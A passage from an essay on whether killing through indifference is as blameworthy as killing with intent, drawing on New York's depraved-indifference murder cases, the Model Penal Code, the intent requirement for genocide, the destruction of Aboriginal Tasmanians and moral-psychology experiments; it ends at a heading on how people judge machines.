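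The officials may still have given those twenty people due weight. Perhaps every alternative would have killed more, and they paid for every improvement that could reasonably reduce the number. If they refused to spend a small sum that would have halved the error rate, they gave ten lives less weight than the money. If they never asked what the error rate was, they may have given the victims no weight at all. The references to predictability and reliability that dropped out of the UN text matter because makers and commanders would have learned from them what to ask.

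Large systems make it easier for everyone to avoid asking what the whole system will do. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that one sensor in a network may detect a possible target, another part may confirm it and a third may attack it, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. Each team may have tested its own part conscientiously while nobody tested the whole. Any disregard then lies mainly with whoever decided to connect the parts without checking what they would do together.

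The same reasoning applies to an AI that takes people's atoms. Its makers could hardly say that nobody had thought of this, since Yudkowsky's sentence has been in print since 2008. They could say that they had carefully considered the danger and judged it negligible. That would be an honest mistake if they had looked for evidence against their opinion and were ready to stop if they found it. If they went ahead because stopping would have cost them money, they would be much more like the foreman.

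But sometimes the makers couldn't have known. Suppose engineers test a machine for years, outside inspectors find nothing wrong with it, and nobody has reason to suspect a fault. It then kills everyone in a village because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. The engineers are like the rescuer whose cable looked sound. They may owe the families compensation and a full account of what happened, just as a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product without having been careless. The villagers have lost as much as the victims of a massacre, but the engineers didn't treat their lives as unimportant, and neither did the machine if it can't weigh reasons.

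## Murder by extreme indifference, and the intent required for genocide

The foreman who saw a woman's hand in the rubble and carried on never wanted her dead, but in much of the United States he could be guilty of murder. New York's highest court has held that the worst of those who kill through indifference deserve as much blame as people who kill on purpose. But if a government destroyed a whole people with the same indifference, international lawyers would not call it genocide. Genocide requires an intent to destroy the group, and someone who doesn't care whether the group survives doesn't have that intent.

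### Four states of mind

American lawyers usually discuss these questions in the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. The Code ranks four states of mind from most to least culpable. Someone causes a death:

- purposely, if causing it is his conscious object;
- knowingly, if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it;
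- recklessly, if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave;
- negligently, if he ought to be aware of such a risk but isn't.

The list doesn't include malice in the sense of wanting harm for its own sake. The nephew who poisons his aunt for her money kills purposely, and so does the enemy who drops the slab because he hates the woman beneath it.

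The Code's homicide sections, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Homicide*, treat both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. The charge is therefore the same whether the killer intended the deaths or only foresaw them, which was the difference between the two bombers. A pilot who destroys a factory because it spoils his view, certain that the blast will kill the people next door, commits murder just as a pilot who aims at them does.

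Reckless killing is normally manslaughter, one grade below murder. Section 210.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it murder if the killer shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The Code doesn't define this indifference, but presumes it when someone kills recklessly during certain crimes, such as robbery, rape, arson or kidnapping. *Depraved Heart Murder* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2015) quotes the drafters' view that some recklessness could fairly be "assimilated to purpose or knowledge". The drafters left juries to decide which cases of recklessness qualify.

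The Code would probably sort the four people who might have moved the slab like this:

| Who moves the slab | State of mind about her death | Offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer | None of the four | None |
| Contractor, who knows people are missing | Reckless | Manslaughter, or murder if the jury finds extreme indifference |
| Foreman | Knowing, if he was practically certain the slab would kill her | Murder |
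| Enemy | Purposeful | Murder |

Negligent killing can't be murder, however little the killer cares about other people. If the contractor had never realised that anyone might be under the rubble, he would have committed at most negligent homicide, even if he failed to realise it because he didn't care about strangers' lives.

In older English and American law, murder required "malice aforethought", but judges gradually came to infer malice from many kinds of killing. Some wrote of a "depraved heart", and a man who fired into a crowd could have malice towards people he had never thought about. Judges who treated indifference as a kind of malice may have been stretching the word to reach a verdict, so these cases are poor evidence that the two attitudes are morally alike.

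### Shots in a crowded bar

New York revised its homicide law in 1965 and did not follow the Code exactly. A person commits "depraved indifference murder" if he recklessly creates a grave risk of death, and so causes a death, under circumstances that show a depraved indifference to human life. The penalty is the same as for intentional murder. New York defines intention as a conscious objective, so someone who is certain that people will die, but isn't trying to kill them, doesn't kill them intentionally. A man who blows up an airliner to claim insurance on its cargo, and gives no thought to the passengers, would have to be charged with depraved indifference murder.

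The leading case for twenty years was *People v Register* (1983). One night in January 1977, the defendant, Register, took a loaded pistol to a bar in Rochester, where he went with a friend. They had been drinking heavily, and Register said several times that he was going to kill somebody that night. After midnight, his friend got into an argument with a man called Willie Mitchell. Register fired at Mitchell, hit someone who was trying to stop the fight, and then shot Mitchell in the stomach. Forty or fifty customers headed for the doors. One of them, Marvin Lindsey, was apparently a friend or acquaintance of Register's. As Lindsey walked past, Register turned and killed him for no reason that anyone could explain.

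The jury acquitted Register of intentional murder but convicted him of depraved indifference murder. He appealed because the trial judge hadn't let the jurors consider his drunkenness when they decided whether he was depravedly indifferent. In New York, drunkenness can show that a defendant lacked intent, but it is no defence to recklessness. The appeal therefore depended on whether "depraved indifference" described Register's state of mind or the circumstances in which he acted.

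The Court of Appeals decided, by four votes to three, that "depraved indifference" described the defendant's situation. Judge Simons wrote for the majority that the phrase measures how dangerous the conduct was, and that the only mental state required is recklessness. The jury had to decide whether reckless conduct was "equal in blameworthiness to intentional murder". Judge Jasen dissented, arguing that the phrase was part of the mental element and that jurors should have been allowed to consider the defendant's drinking. The dissenters also warned that prosecutors would start charging ordinary intentional killers with depraved indifference.

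The majority's interpretation had the strange result that a jury could find a man guilty of depraved indifference even if he cared a great deal about the people he endangered. Suppose a terrified man fires wildly at an attacker in a crowded station, desperate not to hit the children nearby, and kills one of them. The jury could still find him guilty if the risk was high enough.

### Wanting someone dead

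The dissenters were right about prosecutors, who by the 1990s were routinely charging the same killing as both intentional and depravedly indifferent. Juries often convicted on the second charge. In 2002 the court upheld such a verdict in *People v Sanchez*, in which a man had shot a friend in the chest at close range after an argument. It reasoned that killing someone on purpose is the "ultimate manifestation" of indifference to the value of human life.

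Two years later the court took the opposite view. Kenneth Payne and Curtis Cook were neighbours who had been friends for almost twenty years. One evening in April 1998, when both had been drinking, Payne learned that Cook had rung Payne's girlfriend to complain about Payne's dog, although Payne had told him never to contact her. Payne took a 12-gauge shotgun that he called an "elephant gun" next door and shot Cook dead at point-blank range. The jury acquitted Payne of intentional murder but convicted him of depraved indifference murder.

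In *People v Payne*, Judge Rosenblatt (2004) explained that the conviction couldn't stand because indifference to someone's life contrasts with an intent to take it, and Payne plainly meant to kill Cook. More shots or more wounds only make a killing look more intentional. The court dismissed the indictment, although Payne had admitted the shooting. He had asked the trial judge not to let the jury consider any charge less serious than murder.

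*Sanchez* and *Payne* use "indifference" in different senses. In terms of the weighing model, *Sanchez* counts any weight that isn't positive as indifference, so the hater is indifferent too. *Payne* counts only a weight of zero. Both usages are coherent, but *Payne*'s agrees with Lillehammer's account.

Even so, it's odd that Payne could defeat a murder charge by pointing to evidence that he had killed on purpose. The *Model Penal Code* avoids this by counting proof of purpose as proof of recklessness too. New York treats the two as alternatives, on the view that nobody can both aim at a death and merely disregard the risk of it. Three judges later conceded that correcting the law had a drawback, since the court was reversing convictions partly because the evidence of intent was so strong.

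In *People v Suarez* (2005), the New York Court of Appeals decided two stabbing cases together. Santos Suarez stabbed his girlfriend in the throat, chest and abdomen and fled while she bled to death. Trisha McPherson stabbed her former boyfriend once in the chest during a quarrel over child support, called an ambulance at once, and left before it came. Prosecutors argued that Suarez's failure to get help showed indifference, and that McPherson's call for an ambulance did too, because it showed that she hadn't meant to kill. The court said that anyone who could accept both arguments must have misunderstood the crime, and it reversed both convictions.

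The court also gave the definition that New York lawyers now use. A depravedly indifferent killer acts "not because one intends harm, but because one simply doesn't care" whether grievous harm results. The court's examples include firing into a crowd, poisoning a well, opening the lion's cage at a zoo, leaving a time bomb in a public place and dropping stones from a bridge onto a busy road. In most of them, the killer doesn't know who will die, and no particular death would matter to him. In an 1854 case, the court had limited the crime to people who endangered many others indiscriminately.

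The court now allows a few exceptions where only one person is in danger. In one, robbers left a drunken man without shoes on a dark, snowy road, where a truck hit him. In another, a youth pushed a boy into the water, saw that he didn't come up, told the boy's friends he was swimming away, and left him to drown. In a third, a man killed someone by firing a shotgun at point-blank range without knowing whether the shell was live or a dummy.

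The court also makes an exception for torture and for prolonged, brutal attacks on particularly vulnerable victims. One man beat a three-year-old over five days until the child died, though he hadn't meant to kill. Such a killer may want the child to suffer, which is malice, yet be indifferent to whether the child lives. A court can therefore find both attitudes in one killer, as long as they concern different things.

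### The man who turned on the gas

In February 2003 Larry Feingold, a 52-year-old administrative law judge, tried to kill himself in his twelfth-floor Manhattan flat. He taped up the door, turned on the gas, took tranquillisers and fell asleep. Hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that wrecked his walls and badly damaged several neighbouring flats. He survived, and nobody else was seriously hurt.

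Prosecutors charged Feingold with first-degree reckless endangerment, which uses the same phrase about depraved indifference as the murder statute. The trial judge found that he had been extremely reckless because he was depressed and absorbed in his own troubles, not because he lacked regard for other people's lives. The judge thought *Register* required him to convict anyway, and sentenced Feingold to five years' probation.

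Judge Smith, writing for a four-to-three majority in *People v Feingold* (2006), overruled *Register* and held that depraved indifference is a mental state. If the trial judge had found that Feingold wasn't depravedly indifferent, Feingold couldn't be guilty of a crime of depraved indifference. The court reduced the conviction to a misdemeanour. The New York courts rewrote the standard jury instruction that year.

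Chief Judge Judith Kaye, dissenting, thought the majority had excused Feingold because of what made him guilty. She argued that a person about to do something deadly in a crowded building should think of his neighbours. Whether he never thought of them or thought of them and didn't care, he showed utter indifference to their lives. She pointed out that under the majority's reasoning he couldn't have been guilty of depraved indifference murder even if the explosion had killed hundreds of people.

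Kaye was asking the court to treat unawareness and unconcern alike, but Feingold wasn't simply unaware. New York law counts people as reckless only if they are aware of a risk and consciously disregard it, and Feingold didn't dispute that he had been reckless. He must have known at some level that gas explodes and that people lived next door. It is hard to reconstruct what he did with that knowledge. If a neighbour had knocked and said that her children were asleep on the other side of the wall, he might have turned off the gas at once. Someone who would have done that isn't indifferent to the children's lives, though he failed badly in his duty to think about them.

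In another of Kaye's examples, a man derails a train to kill himself, and the passengers in other carriages die. The majority agreed that this would be a model case of depraved indifference, because a jury could hardly avoid concluding that he didn't care about them. It also thought a jury might have reached the same conclusion about Feingold. So the two sides mainly disagreed about whether a court may convict a man after finding that he did care.

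Now that depraved indifference is a mental state, a driver can argue that he was too drunk to have it. In 2013 the same court upheld three drunk drivers' convictions for depraved indifference murder, as New York Appellate Digest's *Depraved Indifference Murder Convictions Stemming from Outrageously Reckless Driving While Intoxicated Upheld* (2013) reports. The court held that juries could infer the mental state from the egregious way these defendants had driven. One of them, Martin Heidgen, had driven the wrong way along a Long Island parkway and hit a limousine, killing its driver and a seven-year-old girl.

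The changes also left some prisoners serving sentences for a crime they hadn't committed under the new definition. The court decided that the new definition didn't apply to cases that were final before the court began to change the law in 2003. In *People v Baptiste*, Judge Mercure dated the change for cases still on appeal to 19 October 2004, the day of the *Payne* decision.

### How far the law treats indifference as equal

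The US Supreme Court has also compared the two states of mind. Ricky and Raymond Tison smuggled guns into an Arizona prison in 1978 to free their father, who had killed a guard in an earlier escape. Their car broke down in the desert, so they flagged down a passing family. Their father and another escaped murderer shot the whole family while the brothers watched.

In *Tison v. Arizona* (1987), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the Tison brothers hadn't intended anyone to die, but held that the Constitution allows the death penalty for someone who plays a major part in a felony that results in death and shows reckless indifference to human life. The majority gave the example of a robber who shoots his victim without caring whether he lives, and wrote that this attitude may be "every bit as shocking to the moral sense" as an intent to kill. The robber resembles the machine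 that takes your atoms, because he only wants something his victim has.

This is respectable evidence that indifference can be as blameworthy as an intention to kill. The judges said they were comparing blame, and the New York court required conduct at least as morally reprehensible as intentional murder. But lawmakers elsewhere disagree. Pennsylvania reserves first-degree murder for intentional killings and puts depraved indifference in the third degree, with a lower maximum sentence. In England, someone who intends neither death nor serious injury generally isn't a murderer, however little he cares. New York also reserves first-degree murder for intentional killings with further aggravating features. The *Tison* opinion acknowledges a long tradition of punishing crimes more severely the more purposeful they are.

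Even in New York, most reckless killing is only manslaughter, and the court requires depravity as well as indifference for murder by extreme indifference. The law there treats killing with the worst indifference as equivalent to an average intentional killing.

An intentional killing isn't necessarily malicious either, as the nephew's case shows. So the cases support the view that "I had nothing against her" is a poor excuse. But they leave open whether hatred makes a killing worse, and some statutes suggest that it does. New York sets a higher minimum sentence for murder if the killer chose the victim because of a characteristic such as race or religion.

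### Intent to destroy a group

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer, coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and the United Nations adopted a convention against it in December 1948. The Genocide Convention covers five kinds of act:

- killing members of a group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically;
- imposing measures to prevent births;
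- transferring the group's children to another group by force.

These acts are genocide only if the person committing them intends to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such".

A person can have that intent without hatred. Some of the delegates who drafted the Convention wanted it to list motives, and the words "as such" were their compromise. In the case of Goran Jelisić, who killed Muslim prisoners in Bosnia, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2001 that a person may commit genocide for money or power, as long as he also intends to destroy the group. A government that set out to destroy a tribe to reach the oil under its land would therefore commit genocide, even if it would gladly have drilled elsewhere. In Quinn's terms, harm by removal can count as genocide. But if the government polluted the tribe's only river while drilling,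 and let everyone die because cleaning the water was expensive, it would not commit genocide if their deaths played no part in its plans.

It could still be guilty of extermination, which the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, lists as a crime against humanity. Extermination means killing on a large scale, including by depriving people of food or medicine, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The crime does not require an intent to destroy a group. International judges have disagreed about whether recklessness towards the deaths is enough, and later rulings have tended to require an intent to kill or to impose deadly conditions. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, the same as for genocide.

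Under the rule, the machine that freezes everyone to death by taking the sunlight would destroy every national, ethnic, racial and religious group on Earth without committing genocide, because it wouldn't be trying to destroy any of them.

Gain also makes intent harder to prove. In 2015 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held that a pattern of killing proves genocidal intent only if no other reasonable inference is possible. If the killers end up with the group's land, wanting the land is an obvious other explanation, whereas few other explanations are available if they gain nothing.

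### Land, sheep and violence in Tasmania

Historians have argued over this problem most fiercely in the case of Tasmania, which the British called Van Diemen's Land. Aboriginal people had lived there for some 40,000 years when the British settled it in 1803. At first the colonists were few and kept mainly to small settlements. Between 1817 and 1824 their numbers grew from about 2,000 to about 12,600, and the government granted large areas of open grassland for grazing. By 1823 the colony had roughly 200,000 sheep. Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo on the same grassland, which they had kept open by burning it.

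From the mid-1820s the two sides fought the Black War. Aboriginal bands speared stockmen and burned huts. Colonists attacked camps at night, locating them by the light of their fires. Settlers and sealers had also been abducting Aboriginal women and children for years. The fighting killed more than 200 colonists and, on most estimates, between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people.

Governor George Arthur declared martial law in the settled districts in November 1828, and later offered £5 for each adult and £2 for each child whom colonists captured alive. In October 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the country in a moving cordon, the Black Line, to drive the remaining bands onto a peninsula. They captured two people. A builder and lay preacher named George Augustus Robinson then persuaded or pressed most of the survivors to give themselves up. The government sent about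 200 people to islands in Bass Strait, mainly Flinders Island, where disease, poor food and despair killed most of them. Only 47 were left when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, although writers long claimed that they died out in 1876 with a woman named Truganini. Many people descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the islands, and about 30,000 Tasmanians identified themselves as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

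Nobody knows how many people lived on the island in 1803. Most estimates are between 3,000 and 8,000, though the writer Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 for fewer than 2,000. The uncertainty hardly affects the scale of the disaster, since a fall to about 200 is a loss of at least nine in ten on any of these figures. But it greatly affects how much of the loss the known violence can explain:

| Population in 1803 | Loss by the mid-1830s, if 200 remained | Share of the loss that 600 to 900 killings would explain |
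|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 33 to 50 per cent |
| 4,000 | 3,800 | 16 to 24 per cent |
| 8,000 | 7,800 | 8 to 12 per cent |

This calculation is rough because it leaves out unreported killings and those before the war, and some of the people missing from the count were living with sealers or settlers. If the original population was large, most of the loss must have come from hunger, disease, abduction, falling births and hidden killings, in proportions nobody can now determine. Those causes differ widely in what they reveal about the colonists' aims. A man who shoots a family at its campfire means to kill them, but a settler who grazes his sheep on their hunting ground may never have thought about what they will eat.

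### Whether Tasmania was a genocide

Lemkin counted Tasmania as a genocide and wrote a chapter on it for a history he never finished. Among later historians, Tony Barta went furthest in separating genocide from intent. In "Relations of Genocide" (1987), he argued that Australia was a genocidal society without a genocidal state. The government might sincerely try to protect Aboriginal people, but the colony lived by taking the land they needed to survive. For Barta, genocide was a relation between two ways of life, sheep farming and hunting, that couldn't share the same land. He thought historians could recognise it from the outcome, without finding an order to exterminate anyone.

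Barta's account explains why kind intentions did so little good, but it makes genocide hard to blame on anybody. A shepherd who arrived as a convict had no choice about joining the colony and may have harmed no one. If he took part in a genocide simply by standing in this relation, we can say he took part without accusing him of anything in particular. The people who could have changed the relation, such as the officials who went on granting land, may still be to blame.

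Patrick Wolfe argued in "Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native" (2006) that some colonisers want local people's labour, but settlers want their land and come to stay. He said this gives settler societies a "logic of elimination", which can work through killing people, expelling them, removing their children, or absorbing them until no separate group is left to claim the land. He thought settler colonialism was always eliminatory but not always genocidal.

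In Wolfe's account, elimination is much closer to an aim than to a side effect. A farmer whose flocks need the whole valley also needs the hunters to stop burning the grass and spearing the sheep. He wants them gone, so the harm to them is a harm by removal. But he may not want them dead. He would be satisfied if they lived somewhere else, and the Convention doesn't treat driving people away as genocide in itself. As sheep farming spread across the island, though, the hunters had fewer and fewer places to go. This raises the closeness problem again, because a settler who says he only wanted the hunters to leave, when they had nowhere to go, resembles the potholers who only wanted to blow the fat man to pieces, not to kill him.

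Henry Reynolds did much to make Australians aware of frontier violence, but he doubted that the colonial government had committed genocide. In *An Indelible Stain?* (2001) he argued that Arthur wanted to end Aboriginal resistance and protect the settlers, and that ministers in London feared the extinction of the Tasmanians rather than seeking it. Some settlers called for extermination, but that wasn't government policy. Reynolds also insisted that the Aboriginal Tasmanians had fought a war, and fought it well enough to frighten the colony. This matters to the question of intent because an army that wants to defeat an enemy doesn't necessarily want to destroy a people.

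The title of his book comes from a letter that Sir George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, sent to Arthur in November 1830. Murray warned that the whole race might soon become extinct. He wrote that any policy that openly or secretly aimed at this would leave "an indelible stain" on the character of the British government.

Murray's letter is good evidence against an intention to destroy, at least in London, but it is also evidence that the government knew what might happen. Murray was neither malicious nor indifferent. But the government went on selling and granting land, so he resembles the general who regrets the villagers' deaths and shells the village anyway. Attitudes among the British in Tasmania varied. Many cared less than Murray did, and some hated the people they were fighting.

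Tom Lawson argues in *The Last Man* (2014) that historians have been too ready to excuse the government, and that genocide was the likely result of British policy however benevolent the officials thought they were being. Even Robinson, who said he wanted to save the survivors, took them from their country to a place where they died, and tried to replace their language and religion with his own. Lawson's argument is strongest for the years on Flinders Island, when officials controlled what people ate and where they lived, and could see from the burials how many were dying. If the officials had known that the settlement would kill nearly everyone and kept it open to have the land, their conduct would have come close to meeting the Convention's clause on conditions of life. If they hoped each year that the deaths would stop, they were culpably slow to act, but they were not trying to destroy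 anyone.

### Wells and the Martians

H. G. Wells got the idea for *The War of the Worlds* (1898) from a remark his brother Frank made about the Tasmanians. In the first chapter, the narrator asks readers not to judge the invading Martians too harshly. He recalls that humans destroyed the bison and the dodo, and says that European immigrants wiped out the Tasmanians within fifty years. He then asks whether we are "such apostles of mercy as to complain" if the Martians fought in the same spirit.

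Wells repeats the mistaken claim that no Tasmanians survived, and he calls them an inferior race, though perhaps with some irony. He also combines intent and indifference, which the historians separate. He calls the destruction of the Tasmanians a war of extermination, which implies intent. But his Martians have minds that are "vast and cool and unsympathetic", and they come because their own planet is dying. They clear people away and also use them for their blood. Late in the book, a soldier says that it was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants, a comparison that predates Hawking's engineer by more than a century.

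The narrator's question is about who may complain. A British reader of 1898 might have sounded hypocritical accusing the Martians, but a Tasmanian could have made the same accusation without hypocrisy. If the Martians wrong human beings without hating them, then the colonists could have wronged the Tasmanians in the same way.

### A proper name for destruction for gain

A critic can argue that the intent rule excludes the most common way of destroying a people. Lemkin's word "genocide" became famous because of the Nazis, who pursued the murder of Jews even when this deprived them of labour and trains they needed for the war. Colonists and companies have usually wanted land, gold or rubber. If genocide requires an aim to destroy, those who destroy a people for profit can truthfully say in their defence that they didn't care whether it survived. In a New York murder case, admitting the same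 indifference to human life might help prove guilt.

The American lawyer Alexander Greenawalt proposed a partial remedy in 1999. He argued that in some cases it should be enough that a person committed one of the listed acts against members of a group, knowing that the campaign he was joining would destroy the group in whole or in part. This would bring the law of genocide closer to the *Model Penal Code*'s treatment of murder, under which someone who knows that his act will kill is as guilty as someone who wants it to. It wouldn't cover Murray, who wrote only that extinction might come and so was reckless at most on the Code's scale.

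Defenders of the present rule reply that genocide is a particular wrong, and that other wrongs can be just as grave. In 2005, a United Nations commission on Darfur under the Italian judge Antonio Cassese concluded that the Sudanese government had not pursued a policy of genocide, but added that crimes against humanity might be no less serious. If a driver picks out twenty members of one church and runs them down, every other member has reason to think that she is next. A driver who runs down twenty people because he is late has also done something terrible, but the survivors have no such reason to be afraid once they are out of his way.

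Some defenders say instead that genocide is special because the world loses a people, with its language and ways of living. But that loss is just as great when nobody intended it, so it can't justify a rule about intention. Defenders need a reason that concerns the attitude itself. One is that someone who tries to destroy a group denies that it has any right to exist, while someone who ignores the group doesn't consider whether it has one.

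This reason doesn't require hatred. It would apply to the government that wiped out a tribe for the oil, but much less clearly to the one that polluted the river. Treating these as different crimes needn't excuse the officials or console the victims, since a prosecutor can call the first genocide and the second extermination, and ask for life imprisonment in both. If the people who drank from the river lost everything, it may still seem absurd to tell them that they suffered a different crime because the officials weren't thinking about them.

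The defence would be more convincing if the two names had the same consequences. States that have joined the Genocide Convention must prevent genocide, and one can usually take another to the International Court of Justice for failing in that duty. Extermination has no comparable treaty, though governments have agreed to negotiate one on crimes against humanity in 2028 and 2029. "Genocide" also carries a stigma that "extermination" doesn't, and judges at the Rwanda tribunal called it the crime of crimes. These differences give governments a reason to argue about their intent when they should be answering for what they knew. A treaty on crimes against humanity would remove much of the unfairness without changing the definition of genocide.

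## The chairman, the shock and the silent room: what experiments show

New York's judges argued for more than twenty years about whether a killer who doesn't care is as bad as one who means to kill. Psychologists and philosophers have asked the public similar questions. They have also given volunteers electric shocks, or left them out of games, to test whether another person's attitude changes how the experience feels.

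In these studies, onlookers read about a harm and judge the person who caused it, while victims experience the harm and rate their pain or distress. How strongly people condemn an act doesn't always match how much it hurts, so we need to look at the two kinds of evidence separately.

### The chairman who doesn't care

For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave short stories to people in a Manhattan park. Seventy-eight people read one of two versions of the first story. In one version, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment" (as reprinted in Machery's *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, 2008). He only wants the profit, so he starts the program, and the environment suffers. In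 the other version, the program will help the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that.

The chairman is clearly unconcerned, since he knows about the harm and gives it no weight. Yet Knobe reports that 82 per cent of those who read the first version said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally.

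In Knobe's second story, a lieutenant sends a squad up a hill, knowing that enemy fire will kill some of the soldiers, and says he doesn't care what happens to them. Of the people who read this version, 77 per cent said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In another version, the lieutenant is just as indifferent but his order moves the soldiers out of danger, and 30 per cent said he did that intentionally. Across both of Knobe's stories, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

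The result has replicated unusually well. In 2018 a large replication project called Many Labs 2 gave the chairman story to nearly 8,000 people in many countries. On a seven-point scale of how intentional the outcome was, they rated the harm at about 5.3 and the help at about 2.2.

Philosophers have debated what the result shows about the word "intentionally". Machery thinks people count a side effect as intentional when they see it as a drawback that the agent accepts to get a benefit. He tested this with a man who wants the largest smoothie in the shop and doesn't care that the price has gone up by a dollar. Nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, although paying it isn't immoral. In a version where the drink came with a free commemorative cup, far fewer said he got the cup intentionally. If Machery is right, people who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally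 may mean only that he knowingly accepted the harm to get a benefit.

The ratings for blame and praise bear more directly on indifference. Both chairmen have the same attitude, but the one who causes harm gets heavy blame and the one who causes good gets almost no credit. Strawson's remarks about resentment and gratitude predict this. Most people seem to think that an agent should give some weight to the harm he does, so he falls short by giving it none.

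Whether the agent cares also matters to onlookers. In 2008 Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian described a city planner who cleans up toxic waste, knowing that this will put people out of work, and feels terrible about it. Fewer than a third of their readers said he increased unemployment intentionally. Unlike the chairman, who is unconcerned about the harm he causes, the planner cares about it but gives the cleanup more weight. He also has a better goal than the chairman, though, so we can't tell how much of the difference in readers' judgments comes from his regret.

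Knobe didn't include a chairman who hates rivers and starts the program to poison them. The uncaring chairman's blame score was below the top of the scale, so people could have given a malicious chairman a higher one, but we can't tell from the study whether they would.

### Wanting harm and expecting it

People consider intentional harm worse than accidental harm, which the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2015) calls one of the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology. He opens his review with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being kicked and being stumbled over. The remark doesn't cover indifference, as when a man sees a dog asleep in a doorway and treads on it because stepping over it is a nuisance.

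Cushman came closer to this third case in an experiment published in 2008. In one of his stories, a sculpture student called Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. He varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought the welding would burn it, and whether it did. People's judgments of how wrong her action was depended much more on whether she expected the burn than on whether she wanted it. So if Jenny expects the burn and carries on without wanting it, people judge her action to be nearly as wrong as if she had wanted it. However, Cushman doesn't specify whether she is indifferent to her partner's hand or is sorry about burning it but in a hurry.

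*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested an assumption behind the Model Penal Code. As Jones, Shen and colleagues explain, the Code relies on ordinary people to sort defendants into its four states of mind and to rank these as the Code does. The study used 150 short scenarios based on 30 themes, each with five versions in which the main character causes harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without any fault.

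People mostly recognised purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct and punished it in the expected order. But they confused knowing and reckless harm about 45 per cent of the time. They punished both about equally, and less than purposeful harm. Ginther and colleagues (2014) examined how far such results depend on wording in *The Language of Mens Rea*. A later legal commentary, *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories*, still describes people as failing to punish knowing harm consistently more than reckless harm.

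Volunteers draw their sharpest line between purposeful offenders, whom they judge most harshly, and knowing and reckless ones, whom they group together. The Code instead groups purposeful and knowing killings together as murder. The volunteers' judgments are some evidence that onlookers regard aiming at harm as worse than accepting it. But a purposeful offender needn't be malicious, and a knowing or reckless one may be sorry about the harm. The scenarios sort offenders by what they aimed at and expected, so they don't separate those who cared a little about the victim from those who didn't care at all.

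### Whether intended damage looks bigger

People who judge malice more harshly may be misjudging the damage. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, found that people rate a harm as larger when they believe someone intended it. In one study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. Some read that he made the bad investment on purpose, and others that it was an innocent mistake. The first group thought the pay cut did more harm, The Huffington Post reported, although the employees lost the same amount in both versions.

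Ames and Fiske found the same effect when people estimated damage in money, even when offered a reward for accuracy. They attribute the whole effect to a wish to blame. They suggest that societies may spend too much on preventing intended harms while neglecting unintended harms that do more damage.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on a strong feeling that malice is worse. If onlookers imagine a murdered woman suffering more than a woman who died in an accident, they aren't comparing identical outcomes, even when the story says the two deaths were identical. They may judge the murderer more harshly partly because of the extra suffering they imagined.

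But this can't be the whole explanation, because people can condemn intentional acts more than accidents without exaggerating the harm. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, people rated the victims' pain slightly higher in stories about accidents (6.38) than in stories about intentional harm (6.16). They still found the intentional acts much less permissible (an average of 2.59 against 4.98) and wanted to punish them more (6.40 against 3.98). In *When empathy leads to aggression* (2025), other volunteers gave an average punishment of 54.5 to someone who hurt a person on purpose, 37.1 to someone who deliberately attacked an object, and 21.4 to someone who hurt a person by accident. Since they punished a deliberate attack on an object more than an accidental injury to a person, they must have been punishing the aggressor's attitude as well as the damage.

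All these studies compare intentional harm with accidental harm. The chief executive either meant to lose the money or made an honest mistake. Participants did not read about an indifferent executive, who saw that the investment would ruin his staff but approved it because he found it boring to read the alternatives.

### Harming for gain and harming in anger

In five experiments published in 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham studied people's willingness to do harm themselves. They distinguished instrumental violence, which people commit to get something, from moral violence, which people commit because they think the victim deserves it. They wanted to know which kind becomes easier when people dehumanise the victim, that is, see him as less than fully human, for instance as less able to think or feel.

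In one set of surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more willing to support sweatshops, animal experiments, and drone strikes that kill civilians as a side effect. The same attitude didn't predict support for the death penalty or for drone strikes that kill terrorists. In an experiment, the same researchers described strangers in either humanising or dehumanising language. The dehumanising language made people more willing to hurt a stranger for money, but no more willing to hurt one for behaving immorally.

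People also adjusted their view of the victim to suit their reason for harming him. They came to see a stranger as less human when they imagined harming him for money, but when they imagined punishing a stranger whom the researchers had described as low in humanity, they saw him as more human. These results fit the idea that to hate someone is to acknowledge him, at least when the hatred takes the form of a grievance, and Adam Smith's view that we want an enemy to know why he is suffering.

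The angry person doesn't necessarily treat his victim better, since a torturer also pays close attention to what his victim feels. The volunteers only imagined the harm, and their moral anger was at people who had supposedly done something wrong, so the findings may not apply to someone who hates a whole nation. The findings do suggest that appeals to a victim's humanity work better with people who would harm him for gain than with people who think he deserves it.

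### How people judge machines

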